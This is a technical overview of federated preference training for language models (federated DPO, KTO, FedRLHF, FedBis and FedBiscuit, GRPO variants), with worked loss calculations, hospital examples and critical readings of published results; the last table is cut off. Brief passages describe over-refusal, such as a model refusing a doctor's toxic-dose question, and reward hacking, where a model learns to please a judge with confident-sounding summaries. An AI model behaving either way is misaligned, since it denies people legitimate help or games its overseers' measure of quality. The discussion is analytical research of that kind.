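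5. If individual clients have several clearly different tasks, the federation tries experts for parts of datasets, as in FedWeave.
6. A client whose local model still wins uses that model for its specialist task. It can keep the shared one for everything else.

For three hospitals with similar notes, the process will probably end at step 2 or 3.

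## Adding a preference stage: why, and how federated DPO works

Suppose the three hospitals now have a shared model that summarises letters and lists drugs in the agreed format. A preference stage would need another dataset and another series of rounds, so it is worth adding only if it can do something that more SFT can't.

### What SFT leaves out

SFT trains the model to imitate whatever responses the clients hold. If one hospital's summaries tend to omit allergies, the model learns to omit them too. If a client's data include a detailed answer to a dangerous request, SFT makes that answer more likely, just as it would a good answer.

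The loss also has no way to mark a response as bad. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, complies 30% of the time, and otherwise gives a confused or irrelevant response. SFT on a refusal might raise the refusal rate to 35%, but that increase could come entirely from the confused or irrelevant responses, so the model would still comply 30% of the time. A preference pair that marks compliance as the worse response trains the model directly against complying.

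A reference response to a writing task is also rarely the only good one, as *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on training a small language model, points out. Preference training helped most on tasks where people can tell good responses from bad ones but can't list all the good ones. Writing a discharge summary is one such task, since a doctor can easily pick the better of two. A drug list has one right answer, so SFT is probably enough.

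Finally, SFT doesn't teach a model to refuse unless the data contain refusals, and hospital notes don't. Ye and colleagues started OpenFedLLM's preference experiments from an instruction-tuned model that refused only 15.6% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. In *FedLLM-Bench* (2024), Ye, Ge and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B refused 9.4%.

### SFT on refusals as an alternative

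Those low refusal rates may reflect the data more than the method. OpenFedLLM's starting model was an "uncensored" one, trained on filtered data without refusals. A developer can instead put refusals into the SFT data, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a loss for this:

$$\alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

$L_{\text{harmful}}$ is the SFT loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and $L_{\text{harmless}}$ is the SFT loss on ordinary instructions paired with answers. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful. In one variant, each refusal begins with a few words of agreement, which presumably teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to agree.

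This alternative suits a federation because the server could send every client the same public set of refusals, and the clients would not need preference pairs, a reference model or a second training stage.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compares the two methods, though in centralised training. It trains a small add-on that makes a model behave like a safer version of itself. SFT trains the add-on to imitate the safer version's responses, while DPO trains it to prefer them to the original model's responses. SFT alone produced fluent text but limited safety gains, and DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse. SFT followed by DPO produced fluent and safe text. The good responses came from the same safer model in each case, so differences in their quality can't explain the result.

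Neither OpenFedLLM nor FedLLM-Bench includes this comparison for federated training. SFT on the preferred half of each pair would be an obvious baseline, showing how much the dispreferred half adds. A federation that mainly wants refusals could reasonably try SFT first, because it needs fewer resources. The argument for a preference stage is stronger when clients also want better answers and find them easier to judge than to write.

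### The DPO loss and one worked pair

DPO compares the model in training with the reference model by the probability that each gives to a response $y$ after reading the instruction. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is the response's log-ratio:

$$\rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and dispreferred response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

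$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

A log-ratio of 0 means that training hasn't changed the response's probability. The number inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2 and the dispreferred one has a log-ratio of −3. The preferred response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the dispreferred one is about one-twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

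The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and 0.62 at a margin of −0.5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly gradually contribute less to training.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, so moving further from the reference could lower the loss only slightly. *Patching LLM Like Software* used $\beta = 0.1$, and *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* used $\beta = 0.2$.

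### One round of FedDPO

Ye and colleagues call the combination of DPO with federated averaging FedDPO. The rounds run as in the SFT stage, but each client trains the adapter on its own preference pairs with the DPO loss, and the server weights clients by their number of pairs. Every client also keeps a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model as the reference.

The reference model has to stay frozen throughout training. Suppose the difference between a pair's two log-ratios grows by 5 each round. After four rounds the difference is 20, the margin is 2 and the update factor has fallen to 0.12. If the clients instead replaced the reference with the latest shared model before each round, every round would start with a margin of 0 and an update factor of 0.5. Training would then keep changing the model as strongly as in the first round, and nothing would hold it near its original behaviour.

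Clients also need the same reference model, because otherwise they would minimise different losses. If the SFT stage used an adapter, the simplest approach is to merge it into the base model's weights and start the preference stage with a new adapter. A client can then get the reference probabilities by switching the new adapter off, without storing a second model. It can also compute them once and save them, since they never change; a hospital with 200 pairs would save 400 numbers.

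Federated DPO generates the same traffic as federated SFT with an adapter of the same size. OpenFedLLM's rank-8 adapter is 17 MB, so 100 rounds with two clients per round transfer about 6.7 GB in total, counting both directions.

### DPO compared with RLHF

Ye and colleagues chose DPO because it needs no reward model and is more stable than RLHF. RLHF also generates new responses continually during training, which is slow on a hospital's single graphics card, and DPO avoids this step.

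*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Under federated averaging, DPO was 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate in every test. For example, with ten clients and preferences about film reviews, DPO scored 76.5% and PPO 70.9%.

However, the comparison favours DPO in two ways. PPO used a fixed, general-purpose reward model, which may not score film reviews or insecure code reliably. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability, which is close to what DPO optimises, whereas PPO trains the model to write good responses. The models were also very small, with 82 million and 1.1 billion parameters. DPO is clearly easier to run across clients, but these results don't show that it produces a better assistant.

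### OpenFedLLM's two preference experiments

Ye and colleagues ran FedDPO for 100 rounds with five clients. In each round, two of the clients trained for 10 steps each.

The helpfulness experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 instructions, each with four scored responses from different models. The highest-scoring response was treated as preferred, and a random one of the other three as dispreferred. The HH-RLHF experiment used about 161,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, some involving attempts to provoke harmful answers.

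In the table, Vicuna is a conversation test scored out of 10, like MT-Bench, and MMLU is the percentage of general knowledge questions answered correctly. "Refusals" is the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model refused, and HHH is a harmlessness score from a separate test.

| | UltraFeedback: MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench | HH-RLHF: refusals | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.9 | 7.83 | 4.05 | 15.6 | 67.2 | 4.05 |
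| Local training | 36.0 | 8.29 | 4.35 | 31.4 | 74.1 | 4.10 |
| FedAvg | 37.1 | 8.44 | 4.52 | 39.0 | 75.9 | 4.20 |
| FedProx | 37.4 | 8.24 | 4.46 | 19.2 | 72.4 | 4.12 |
| SCAFFOLD | 38.6 | 8.37 | 4.16 | 44.8 | 75.9 | 4.22 |
| FedAvgM | 37.4 | 8.38 | 4.39 | 42.9 | 77.6 | 4.22 |

On UltraFeedback, FedAvg had the best conversation scores. In Ye and colleagues' results, local training beat FedProx on Vicuna and SCAFFOLD on MT-Bench, although they write that every federated algorithm consistently beat local training on this dataset.

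The refusal rates on HH-RLHF changed much more. Federated averaging raised them from 15.6% to 39.0%, and local training raised them to 31.4%. FedProx raised them only to 19.2%, probably because its penalty for moving away from the shared model slowed learning, as Ye and colleagues suggest. Helpfulness rose slightly in every case, so the extra refusals didn't make ordinary conversation worse.

A refusal rate near 39% on 520 requests has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of requests alone, so FedAvg's lead of almost 8 points over local training is probably real, though no repeated runs are reported. The HHH percentages are consistent with a test of 58 questions, and if so, FedAvg's lead there is one question. The federated model also had more training. Over 1,000 steps in batches of 32, local training processed 32,000 pairs, while federated training, with two clients per round,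 processed 64,000.

The experiments have other limits. Ye and colleagues split the data at random, so the clients had similar preferences, which real clients may not. The starting model was trained on data without refusals, which left unusual room for improvement, and a modern instruction-tuned model would probably start higher. There was no centralised baseline, so we can't tell how much worse federated training did than centralised training would have. Even the SCAFFOLD model failed to refuse 55% of harmful requests, so none of these models would be safe to release on this evidence.

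### Preferences from real users

FedLLM-Bench splits the data by real user instead of at random. Its preference data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Ye and colleagues treated each of 747 users as a client, with an average of 13 preference pairs per client and 9,508 in total. They started from Alpaca-7B.

Federated averaging clearly improved conversation scores, from 6.31 to 7.06 on Vicuna and from 3.96 to 4.44 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Local training reached 6.62 and 4.12. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose only slightly, from 9.4% to between 11.0% and 16.2%, depending on the algorithm. Chatbot Arena users mostly compare ordinary answers, while HH-RLHF includes many comparisons about harm. The starting models also differed, but the most likely explanation is that preference training teaches refusal only if the preference pairs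 include examples of it. A federation of hospitals that collects only comparisons of summaries, for example, shouldn't expect this training to make its model safer.

DPO also needs both responses to an instruction at the same client, but many systems collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on this feedback, because each example needs only one response, labelled good or bad. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on the Chatbot Arena data, splitting each pair into two labelled responses for KTO.

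| | MT-Bench, first turn | Vicuna | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7.51 | 7.51 | 9.6 |
| DPO with FedAvg | 7.84 | 8.03 | 12.5 |
| KTO with FedAvg | 8.14 | 8.51 | 15.8 |
| KTO with FedAvg, responses shuffled between clients | 8.11 | 8.40 | 12.7 |

(The conversation scores are higher than in FedLLM-Bench because a different judge model gave them.)

KTO beat DPO on all three tests with each of seven federated algorithms. The gains are small but encouragingly consistent. KTO still worked after Spadea and Seneviratne shuffled the responses between clients, which split up many of the preference pairs, so DPO could not be used. With FedAvgM, the model trained with DPO refused 8.7% of requests, only five fewer than the starting model did, so DPO had essentially no effect on refusals there.

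DPO can become much less accurate when data is uneven across clients. Zhu and colleagues trained 11 clients on pairs of secure and insecure code. Average accuracy was 87.2% when each client had a similar mixture and 80.3% when the split was uneven. Some clients changed by more than the average. One fell from 93% to 65% and another from 80% to 60%, while two improved. Clients that lose this much accuracy may need personalised training.

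### What the convergence analysis proves

The early experiments offered no guarantee that FedDPO settles down at all. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* supplies one, under certain assumptions. It bounds the squared length of the pooled loss's gradient, averaged over all rounds. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss. With $R$ rounds, $E$ local steps, $S$ of $N$ clients per round and a learning rate of $\eta$, the bound is

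$$\frac{2D}{\eta E R} + \frac{8M\eta v}{S} + 16M^2\eta^2 E\kappa^2 + \frac{16M^2\eta^2E^2 v}{S}$$

$D$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $M$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $v$ is the noise from training on small batches. $\kappa^2$ measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the pooled one.

Only the $D$ term shrinks with more rounds. With $D = M = v = 1$, $\kappa^2 = 4$, $E = 10$ and two of five clients per round, the largest learning rate that the theorem allows is $\eta = 0.0025$. At that rate, the $D$ term is 0.8 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 1,000, while the other three terms add up to 0.019 in both cases, of which heterogeneity contributes 0.004. Halving the learning rate would cut the heterogeneity term to a quarter but double the $D$ term, so training would take longer.

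*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* illustrates the heterogeneity term with the example of an intensive-care doctor and a casual user who rates restaurant suggestions. Because their preferences differ, neither longer training nor more communication removes the term at a fixed learning rate.

Much of this would hold for any smooth loss, but DPO has the specific property that both $M$ and the bound on $v$ grow in proportion to response length. The safe learning rate therefore shrinks as responses get longer. Preferred responses average 326 tokens in UltraFeedback and 80 in HH-RLHF, so under this theory the learning rate for UltraFeedback should be roughly a quarter of that for HH-RLHF. Another theorem covers clients that start from an out-of-date shared model and adds a penalty proportional to the longest delay.

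The paper also gives a lower bound, under which some problems leave an error of order $E\kappa^2/S$ or $\sqrt{v/(SR)}$ with any algorithm. The $E\kappa^2/S$ term is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, whose heterogeneity term vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero.

The assumptions leave a considerable gap between the theory and a real run:

- The policy is log-linear, which means that it scores each option with a weighted sum of fixed features. A transformer learns its own features. The proof needs this form only to calculate $M$ and $v$ explicitly, and a version for transformers would have to assume that both are bounded.
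- Clients take plain gradient steps, while most language-model training uses adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.
- Clients train and average all parameters. The analysis doesn't cover LoRA adapters or the error from averaging $B$ and $A$ separately.
- A small gradient says nothing about whether the model is helpful or refuses harmful requests.

The experiments used DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, with five clients that each held 120 pairs. Increasing local steps from 1 to 3 to 6 cut the final error from about 0.87 to 0.10 to 0.04, because at such a low learning rate the extra progress outweighed the drift. With $S$ = 1, 3 and 5 clients per round, the final error was about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.10. If the error were a constant plus a term proportional to $1/S$, the first improvement would be five times as large as the second. The improvements were about 0.27 and 0.19, so the results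 support the direction of the prediction better than its exact form.

Centralised DPO converged most slowly in these tests, but this doesn't show that federated training is better. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, which repeated the comparison with the same model and number of pairs, reports that centralised training used 4 pairs per step, while five clients together used 20. The centralised result therefore can't serve as an upper limit on what pooled data would achieve.

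### Signs that preference training is going wrong

A falling DPO loss can hide several problems. The server can't read the clients' responses, but each client can compute a few averages on its own test set and report them.

| Problem | What a client can measure |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal | share of harmless requests that the model refuses |
| Longer answers | average response length, compared with the reference model |
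| Preferred answers becoming less likely | average log-ratio of the preferred responses |
| Lost skills | scores on the tasks from the SFT stage |

*Suan* (2026), which proposes an alternative loss and tests it on eight models, found that DPO and similar methods often lead to **over-refusal** and reduced usefulness. For example, a model that has learned to refuse anything about poisoning can't help a doctor who asks what dose of paracetamol is toxic for a 20 kg child. OpenFedLLM's tests could have missed over-refusal, because AdvBench contains only harmful requests and MT-Bench contains few that merely sound harmful.

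*Index SLM Technical Report* compared refusals written by people with refusals the SFT model generated when a system prompt instructed it to refuse. The human-written refusals were improbable under the SFT model, and training towards them caused over-refusal and severe forgetting. Training on the model's own refusals made it refuse unsafe requests without either side effect. Federated clients can easily use this method because they all have the same SFT model and the server can send them the same system prompt.

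DPO can push a model toward longer answers because a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a response. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.02, a 50-token response gains 1 and a 200-token response gains 4. Training can therefore lower the loss quickly by making long preferred responses more likely. The data can add to this effect, since most of the 747 users in FedLLM-Bench chose the longer response more often than not. Some of those longer answers were surely better, but a model that learns to favor length in general will write discharge summaries that are too long for people to read in the time they have.

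**Preferred answers can become less likely.** The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin (0.5) and loss (0.474) as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the preferred response has become 2.7 times less likely. This can happen when the two responses share most of their words, such as two summaries that differ in a single dose, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be worse than either. *SGDPO* (2025) cites work on this problem under the name "likelihood displacement". One remedy is to add some of the SFT loss on the preferred response.

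In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related imbalance. They found that models learn the preferred and dispreferred responses in a pair unequally, which makes the models less safe. To compensate, they adjust how strongly the model is trained on each response.

**Lost skills.** In FedLLM-Bench, the MMLU score fell from 40.4% to between 39.5% and 40.3% with federated training and to 38.3% with local training. The federated losses are small, perhaps because averaging over many users limits overfitting to any one of them. But MMLU tests general knowledge, so it may miss damage to a narrow skill. The hospitals should rerun their own tests on letters and drug lists after the preference stage, and keep the SFT model in case it still does better on them.

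## Federated RLHF: training rewards and policies across clients

Federated DPO requires every client to train the assistant. RLHF first learns what people prefer, then trains the assistant to produce it in its responses. A federation can have clients do both steps, do only the first, or only score responses that the server generates. This choice determines how much computing power each client needs and what the client reveals about its users.

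### Clients run the whole RLHF loop

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) has clients train both the reward and the policy. The rounds follow federated averaging, except that all clients have equal weight. Within a round, each client repeats the following steps several times.

1. It generates responses with the model and collects feedback on them from its own users.
2. It turns the feedback into rewards.
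3. It takes a training step that makes high-reward responses more likely.

The reward for client $k$ is

$$R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k$$

where $R_k^0$ is an automatic reward, such as a fluency score, $H_k$ is the human feedback and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose a summary has an automatic reward of 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A doctor's approval (+1) raises the reward to 1.1, and disapproval (−1) lowers it to 0.1. Doctors at another hospital may disagree, so the same summary can earn different rewards at different clients.

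DPO can reuse stored preference pairs, but this loop needs judgements of new responses throughout training. With 16 responses per step, 10 steps per round and 100 rounds, each hospital's doctors would have to judge 16,000 summaries. More realistically, each hospital would train a local reward model on fewer judgements and use it to judge the rest, but it would then have to run the reward model as well as the assistant.

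### What the convergence theorem covers

Fan and colleagues prove that the average reward gets close to the best possible one, up to an error with three parts. One halves when the number of rounds doubles, and another halves when the number of clients doubles. The third depends on the weight $\lambda$ and maximum size of the human feedback, and adding rounds or clients does not reduce it. A larger $\lambda$ therefore fits the model more closely to each client's users but weakens the guarantee. This is awkward for RLHF, which aims to learn from feedback, and it happens because the proof treats feedback as a disturbance of limited size.

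The proof also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is always large when the reward is far below its maximum, so training can't get stuck at a mediocre solution. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning, and language models may not satisfy it.

The theorem's error has no separate term for heterogeneity, which seems too optimistic. In the earlier example with losses $(\theta-10)^2$ and $4\theta^2$, if clients take two local steps per round at the theorem's learning rate, the shared model settles at about 2.4 instead of the pooled optimum of 2. Adding more clients of the same two kinds would not move it closer to the optimum.

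### Tests on film ratings and reviews

Fan and colleagues tested FedRLHF on two tasks, both with simulated feedback. In the first, ten clients each represented one user of the film site MovieLens, and a small neural network predicted whether the user would give a film at least four stars. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. However, the paper reports final accuracies for individual clients of between 55.5% and 75.3%, which is impossible if 77.7% is their weighted average.

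The second task used a language model, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2. Five clients, each with about 10,000 film reviews, trained it with PPO to write positive reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Each client's reward was a weighted average of positivity and fluency, and the weight on positivity ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across clients. A review with a positivity of 0.9 and a fluency of 0.4 would earn 0.45 from the client with a weight of 0.1 and 0.85 from the client with a weight of 0.9.

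The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. Centralised training was slightly ahead at first, but FedRLHF overtook it after about 1,500 samples. Fan and colleagues credit the variety of client data, but the centralised model had the same data, and they ran the experiment only once. The clients' preferences did not really conflict, since all of them rewarded positive reviews to some degree. The experiment shows that the RLHF loop can run across clients, but provides little evidence about larger assistants or real disagreements.

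More recent systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each instruction, GRPO generates several responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward. In *FGRPO* (2026), clients train and send only LoRA adapters.

In *Fed-GRPO* (2026), the server gives more weight to clients whose rewards vary more. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards for responses to the same instruction, so it learns nothing if four responses all earn a reward of 1 but gets a clear signal from rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Fed-GRPO clearly beat plain averaging on mathematical reasoning and came close to centralised training. It also cut communication by a factor of 32 without losing accuracy.

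Mathematics suits this design because a program can check the answers, so nobody has to judge thousands of responses, whereas discharge summaries can't be checked this way. According to *FedMOA* (2026), which applies GRPO to clients with different rewards, earlier research on federated reinforcement learning was largely limited to small or linear models.

### Clients train a judge and the server uses it

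Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose FedBis in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. The clients jointly train a judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses to an instruction, and the server trains the assistant.

1. Each client's users ask a model questions, receive two responses to each and choose the one they prefer.
2. The clients train the judge on these choices with federated averaging.
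3. The server generates several responses to each of its own instructions with the assistant, and the judge picks the better response in every pair. Four responses give six pairs.
4. The server trains the assistant on these pairs with DPO.

Because the judge answers "A" or "B", it could learn to always answer "A" if the preferred response always came first in training. Clients therefore train on each pair in both orders, once with "A" as the right answer and once with "B", so that a judge that always answers "A" is right only half the time.

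Wu, Liu and colleagues argue that this judge needs less computing than a usual reward model, which scores one response at a time. The reward model's loss depends on the difference between two scores, so a client has to keep the intermediate results for both responses in memory until it has calculated the update. Suppose a letter has 300 tokens and each of two summaries has 100. The reward model reads the letter twice, once with each summary, so the client keeps intermediate results for 2 × 400 = 800 tokens. The judge reads the letter once with both summaries, for a total of 500 tokens. However, it reads every pair in both orders, so it processes 1,000 tokens in total and, in this example, saves memory but not computation.

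A larger saving is that the judge can be much smaller than the assistant. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter assistant takes up 14 GB and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge 1 GB. A hospital with a modest graphics card could train the judge even if it couldn't train the assistant. The server can also reuse the judge for a different assistant without asking the clients to train again.

The disadvantage is that the server needs its own instructions that resemble the clients' work. Wu, Liu and colleagues had plenty of public Reddit posts, but three hospitals can't give a coordinator their patients' letters. They would have to use artificial letters, which might make the judge's choices less reliable.

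### Several judges to resist reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score well with a reward model or judge without getting better. If a judge slightly favours confident summaries, for example, training may produce summaries that sound certain about doubtful diagnoses, so the judge's scores rise while quality falls. FedBis is less exposed to this than a full RLHF loop because the server can label one fixed set of responses before training, so the judge does not reward new responses that exploit its flaws. The assistant can still learn the judge's existing biases from the labels.

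A single reward model also has to represent clients whose preferences conflict. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) warns that one shared reward averages out these conflicts, such as those between helpfulness and harmlessness.

FedBiscuit, an extension of FedBis, addresses both problems by training an odd number of judges, usually three or five. For the first 50 rounds, any client can help train any judge. The clients then split into groups, one per judge.

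1. The server sends all the judges to every client.
2. Each client measures every judge's loss on some of its own preference pairs and reports the losses.
3. The server assigns each client to the judge with the lowest loss. If a group gets too large, the server moves some of its clients to their next-best judge.
4. Each group trains its own judge, and the server repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds.

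Group sizes can differ by at most one, so 53 clients form groups of 18, 18 and 17. Without this rule, most clients might choose the same judge, leaving another with too little training to be useful.

The judges then decide each of the server's pairs by majority vote, so a trick that fools only one of three judges can't win. If each judge were wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 10.4%. But the errors aren't independent, because the judges start from the same base model and share some of their training data. If all three favor confident summaries, voting doesn't correct that bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

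Regrouping also adds traffic. With 53 clients, three judges and seven regroupings, the server sends 1,113 copies of a judge for regrouping, on top of 2,500 for ordinary training. Every client has to be online for each regrouping, which is realistic for hospitals but not for phones.

### Results on summarisation

In the summarisation experiment, the clients were 53 professional labellers who had made 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Training ran for 500 rounds, and in each round five clients trained a judge for 30 steps. The server then used the judges to train two assistants, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. An independent evaluation model, Auto-J, compared the assistants' summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries written by people. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the assistant won.

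| Assistant | Base model of the judge | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 judges | FedBiscuit, 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Qwen-2 0.5B | 86.7 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma 2B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 7B | 82.6 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen-2 0.5B | 89.6 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma 2B | 86.2 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2 7B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

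Before preference training, Gemma won 67.3% of comparisons and LLaMA won 76.8%, so every trained version improved on its starting model. But the simpler FedBis did better than FedBiscuit in four of the six rows, and using five judges never gave better results than using three. Wu, Liu and colleagues explain that the labellers met regularly to agree on their standards, which left few differences for separate judges to capture.

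The amount of training may also matter. All versions were trained for 500 rounds, so each FedBiscuit judge received about a third as many client updates as the single FedBis judge when there were three judges, and a fifth as many when there were five. The experiment therefore doesn't show how FedBiscuit would perform if each judge were trained as much as the FedBis judge.

A larger judge did not reliably raise win rates either. For Gemma-2B, replacing the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered FedBis's win rate from 86.7% to 82.5% but raised FedBiscuit's by about 2 percentage points.

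Federated DPO did much worse, lowering Gemma's win rate to 49.0% and leaving LLaMA's almost unchanged at 77.0%. Wu, Liu and colleagues write that all the baselines fell by at least 20%, but this isn't true of LLaMA with DPO. They suggest DPO did worse because the clients' stored pairs contain responses unlike the assistant's own, while FedBis trains on responses the assistant generated. This is plausible, but FedBis also had the advantage of more than 42,000 extra posts on the server.

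These win rates measure Auto-J's preferences, which may differ from a reader's. In one published example, a post describes a teenager who changes a light bulb for an old man. FedBiscuit's summary adds that this brought a smile to the man's face, which the post doesn't mention. A hospital would have to check separately for such invented details. In the same example, the summaries from federated DPO and the untrained Gemma break off mid-sentence, so part of FedBiscuit's improvement may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

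### Results on question answering

The second experiment had 200 clients with uneven mixtures of Reddit questions from 18 subject areas. The answer with more likes counted as preferred. After 500 rounds with ten clients per round, GPT-4 Turbo compared the assistants' answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. The win rates below are percentages, corrected for answer length. For FedBis and FedBiscuit, the server used instructions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

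| | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Federated DPO | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| FedBis | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| FedBiscuit, 3 judges | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| FedBiscuit, 5 judges | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit is better for question answering, where clients differ more. The evidence for this is weak, because FedBis did best with Gemma and FedBiscuit's lead with LLaMA amounts to about three of the 805 questions. Each figure also has an uncertainty of roughly 0.3 points. Both methods seem to improve on the starting models, but the results don't justify the extra resources needed for several judges.

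### A later test of FedBiscuit's groups

FedBiscuit assumes that clients with opposite preferences need separate judges. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for personal reward models, which each client finishes training on its own preferences. The study simulated 40 clients in four groups of 10, divided by whether they liked simple or advanced explanations and whether they liked humour.

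After 400 rounds, a single averaged model was right on 50% of test pairs, no better than guessing. Ten local training steps then raised its accuracy to 92%. FedBiscuit's models started at 69% and were at 67% after the same ten steps. The averaged model improved so quickly because every client has to recognise humour before it can like or dislike it. Averaging keeps this shared ability and cancels the clients' opposite opinions of humour. A few local steps are then enough to add each client's opinion.

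The difference was smaller with 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. After 240 local steps, accuracy was 63% for the single model and 57% for FedBiscuit. Kim and colleagues also found that a large majority slows the process. With two groups of 15 clients, two of 5, and ten local steps, the single model was right on only 62% of pairs after 200 rounds and 91% after 400.

Grouping may therefore be unnecessary for personal models, but no client adapts the server's judge before use. If clients' opposite opinions cancel out, a single judge labels the server's pairs more or less at random, and several judges may still do better.

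### Clients return only scores

In a third design, the server generates responses and sends them to the clients, which return only a score for each. The server then combines the scores into one reward and does all the training. *APPA* (2026) uses this design, and its groups score responses with a preference predictor called PluralLLM. Scores for 1,000 responses take about 4 KB, compared with 17 MB for OpenFedLLM's rank-8 adapter.

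*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for AI agents, proposes exchanging even less data. The server suggests several automatic reward formulas, and each client reports how well each formula's scores correlate with outcomes that client has observed. With two formulas and three hospitals, each hospital sends only two numbers. If the hospitals report correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for the first formula and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 for the second, the server picks the second because its correlations add up to 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the first.

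### Training without backpropagation

Training normally relies on backpropagation, which calculates how changing each parameter would affect the loss and needs much more memory than running the model. Zeroth-order methods avoid backpropagation by making a small random change to the model and checking whether the result is better.

*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) applies this idea to RLHF with Par-S²ZPO, a method that divides the model's parameters among the clients.

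1. The server randomly chooses +1 or −1 for every parameter and sends the list to the clients.
2. Each client moves its own share of the parameters slightly in the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone.
3. People at the client compare outputs from the changed and unchanged models.
4. The client sends +1 if they prefer the changed model and −1 if they don't.
5. The server and clients move each share of the parameters in the chosen directions after a +1, and in the opposite directions after a −1.

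For example, suppose a model has four parameters, the list is (+1, −1, −1, +1), and two clients are responsible for two parameters each. If the first client prefers its change and the second rejects its own, the update is (+1, −1, +1, −1) times the learning rate.

For each update, the server sends one bit per parameter and each client sends a single bit. For a rank-8 adapter with 4.2 million parameters, the server's message is about 0.5 MB. Clients never compute gradients, but each must run the model twice and find people to compare the results.

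Wang, Zhang and Ying tested Par-S²ZPO by training small networks to control four simulated robots, such as a swimmer and a two-legged walker, but did not test it on language models. With five clients, Par-S²ZPO beat a version based on federated averaging on all four tasks. Results were similar with 1, 5, 10 and 15 clients when the total number of robot runs stayed the same, which is consistent with the theory.

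The method may not work as well for an assistant, for two reasons. First, the theoretical error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The robot networks had roughly 5,000 parameters, so keeping the bound constant for a 4.2-million-parameter adapter would take about 800 times as many updates. Second, people may not notice the effect of a small change. In the experiments, each client had a panel of 100 simulated judges, and another panel on the server checked every update before accepting it, but three hospitals would struggle to provide that many doctors.

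### Choosing a design

For three hospitals, federated DPO is the simplest starting point if they already have preference pairs and can train the assistant themselves. FedBis is better if their hardware is weak and the server has suitable instructions. It also has stronger evidence than the alternatives, at least for summarisation. The full RLHF loop makes most sense when a program can calculate the reward.

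| | Client computing | Data exchanged | What the server learns | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | trains the assistant on stored pairs | the assistant's adapter, both ways | each client's changes to the assistant | stored responses may be unlike the assistant's own |
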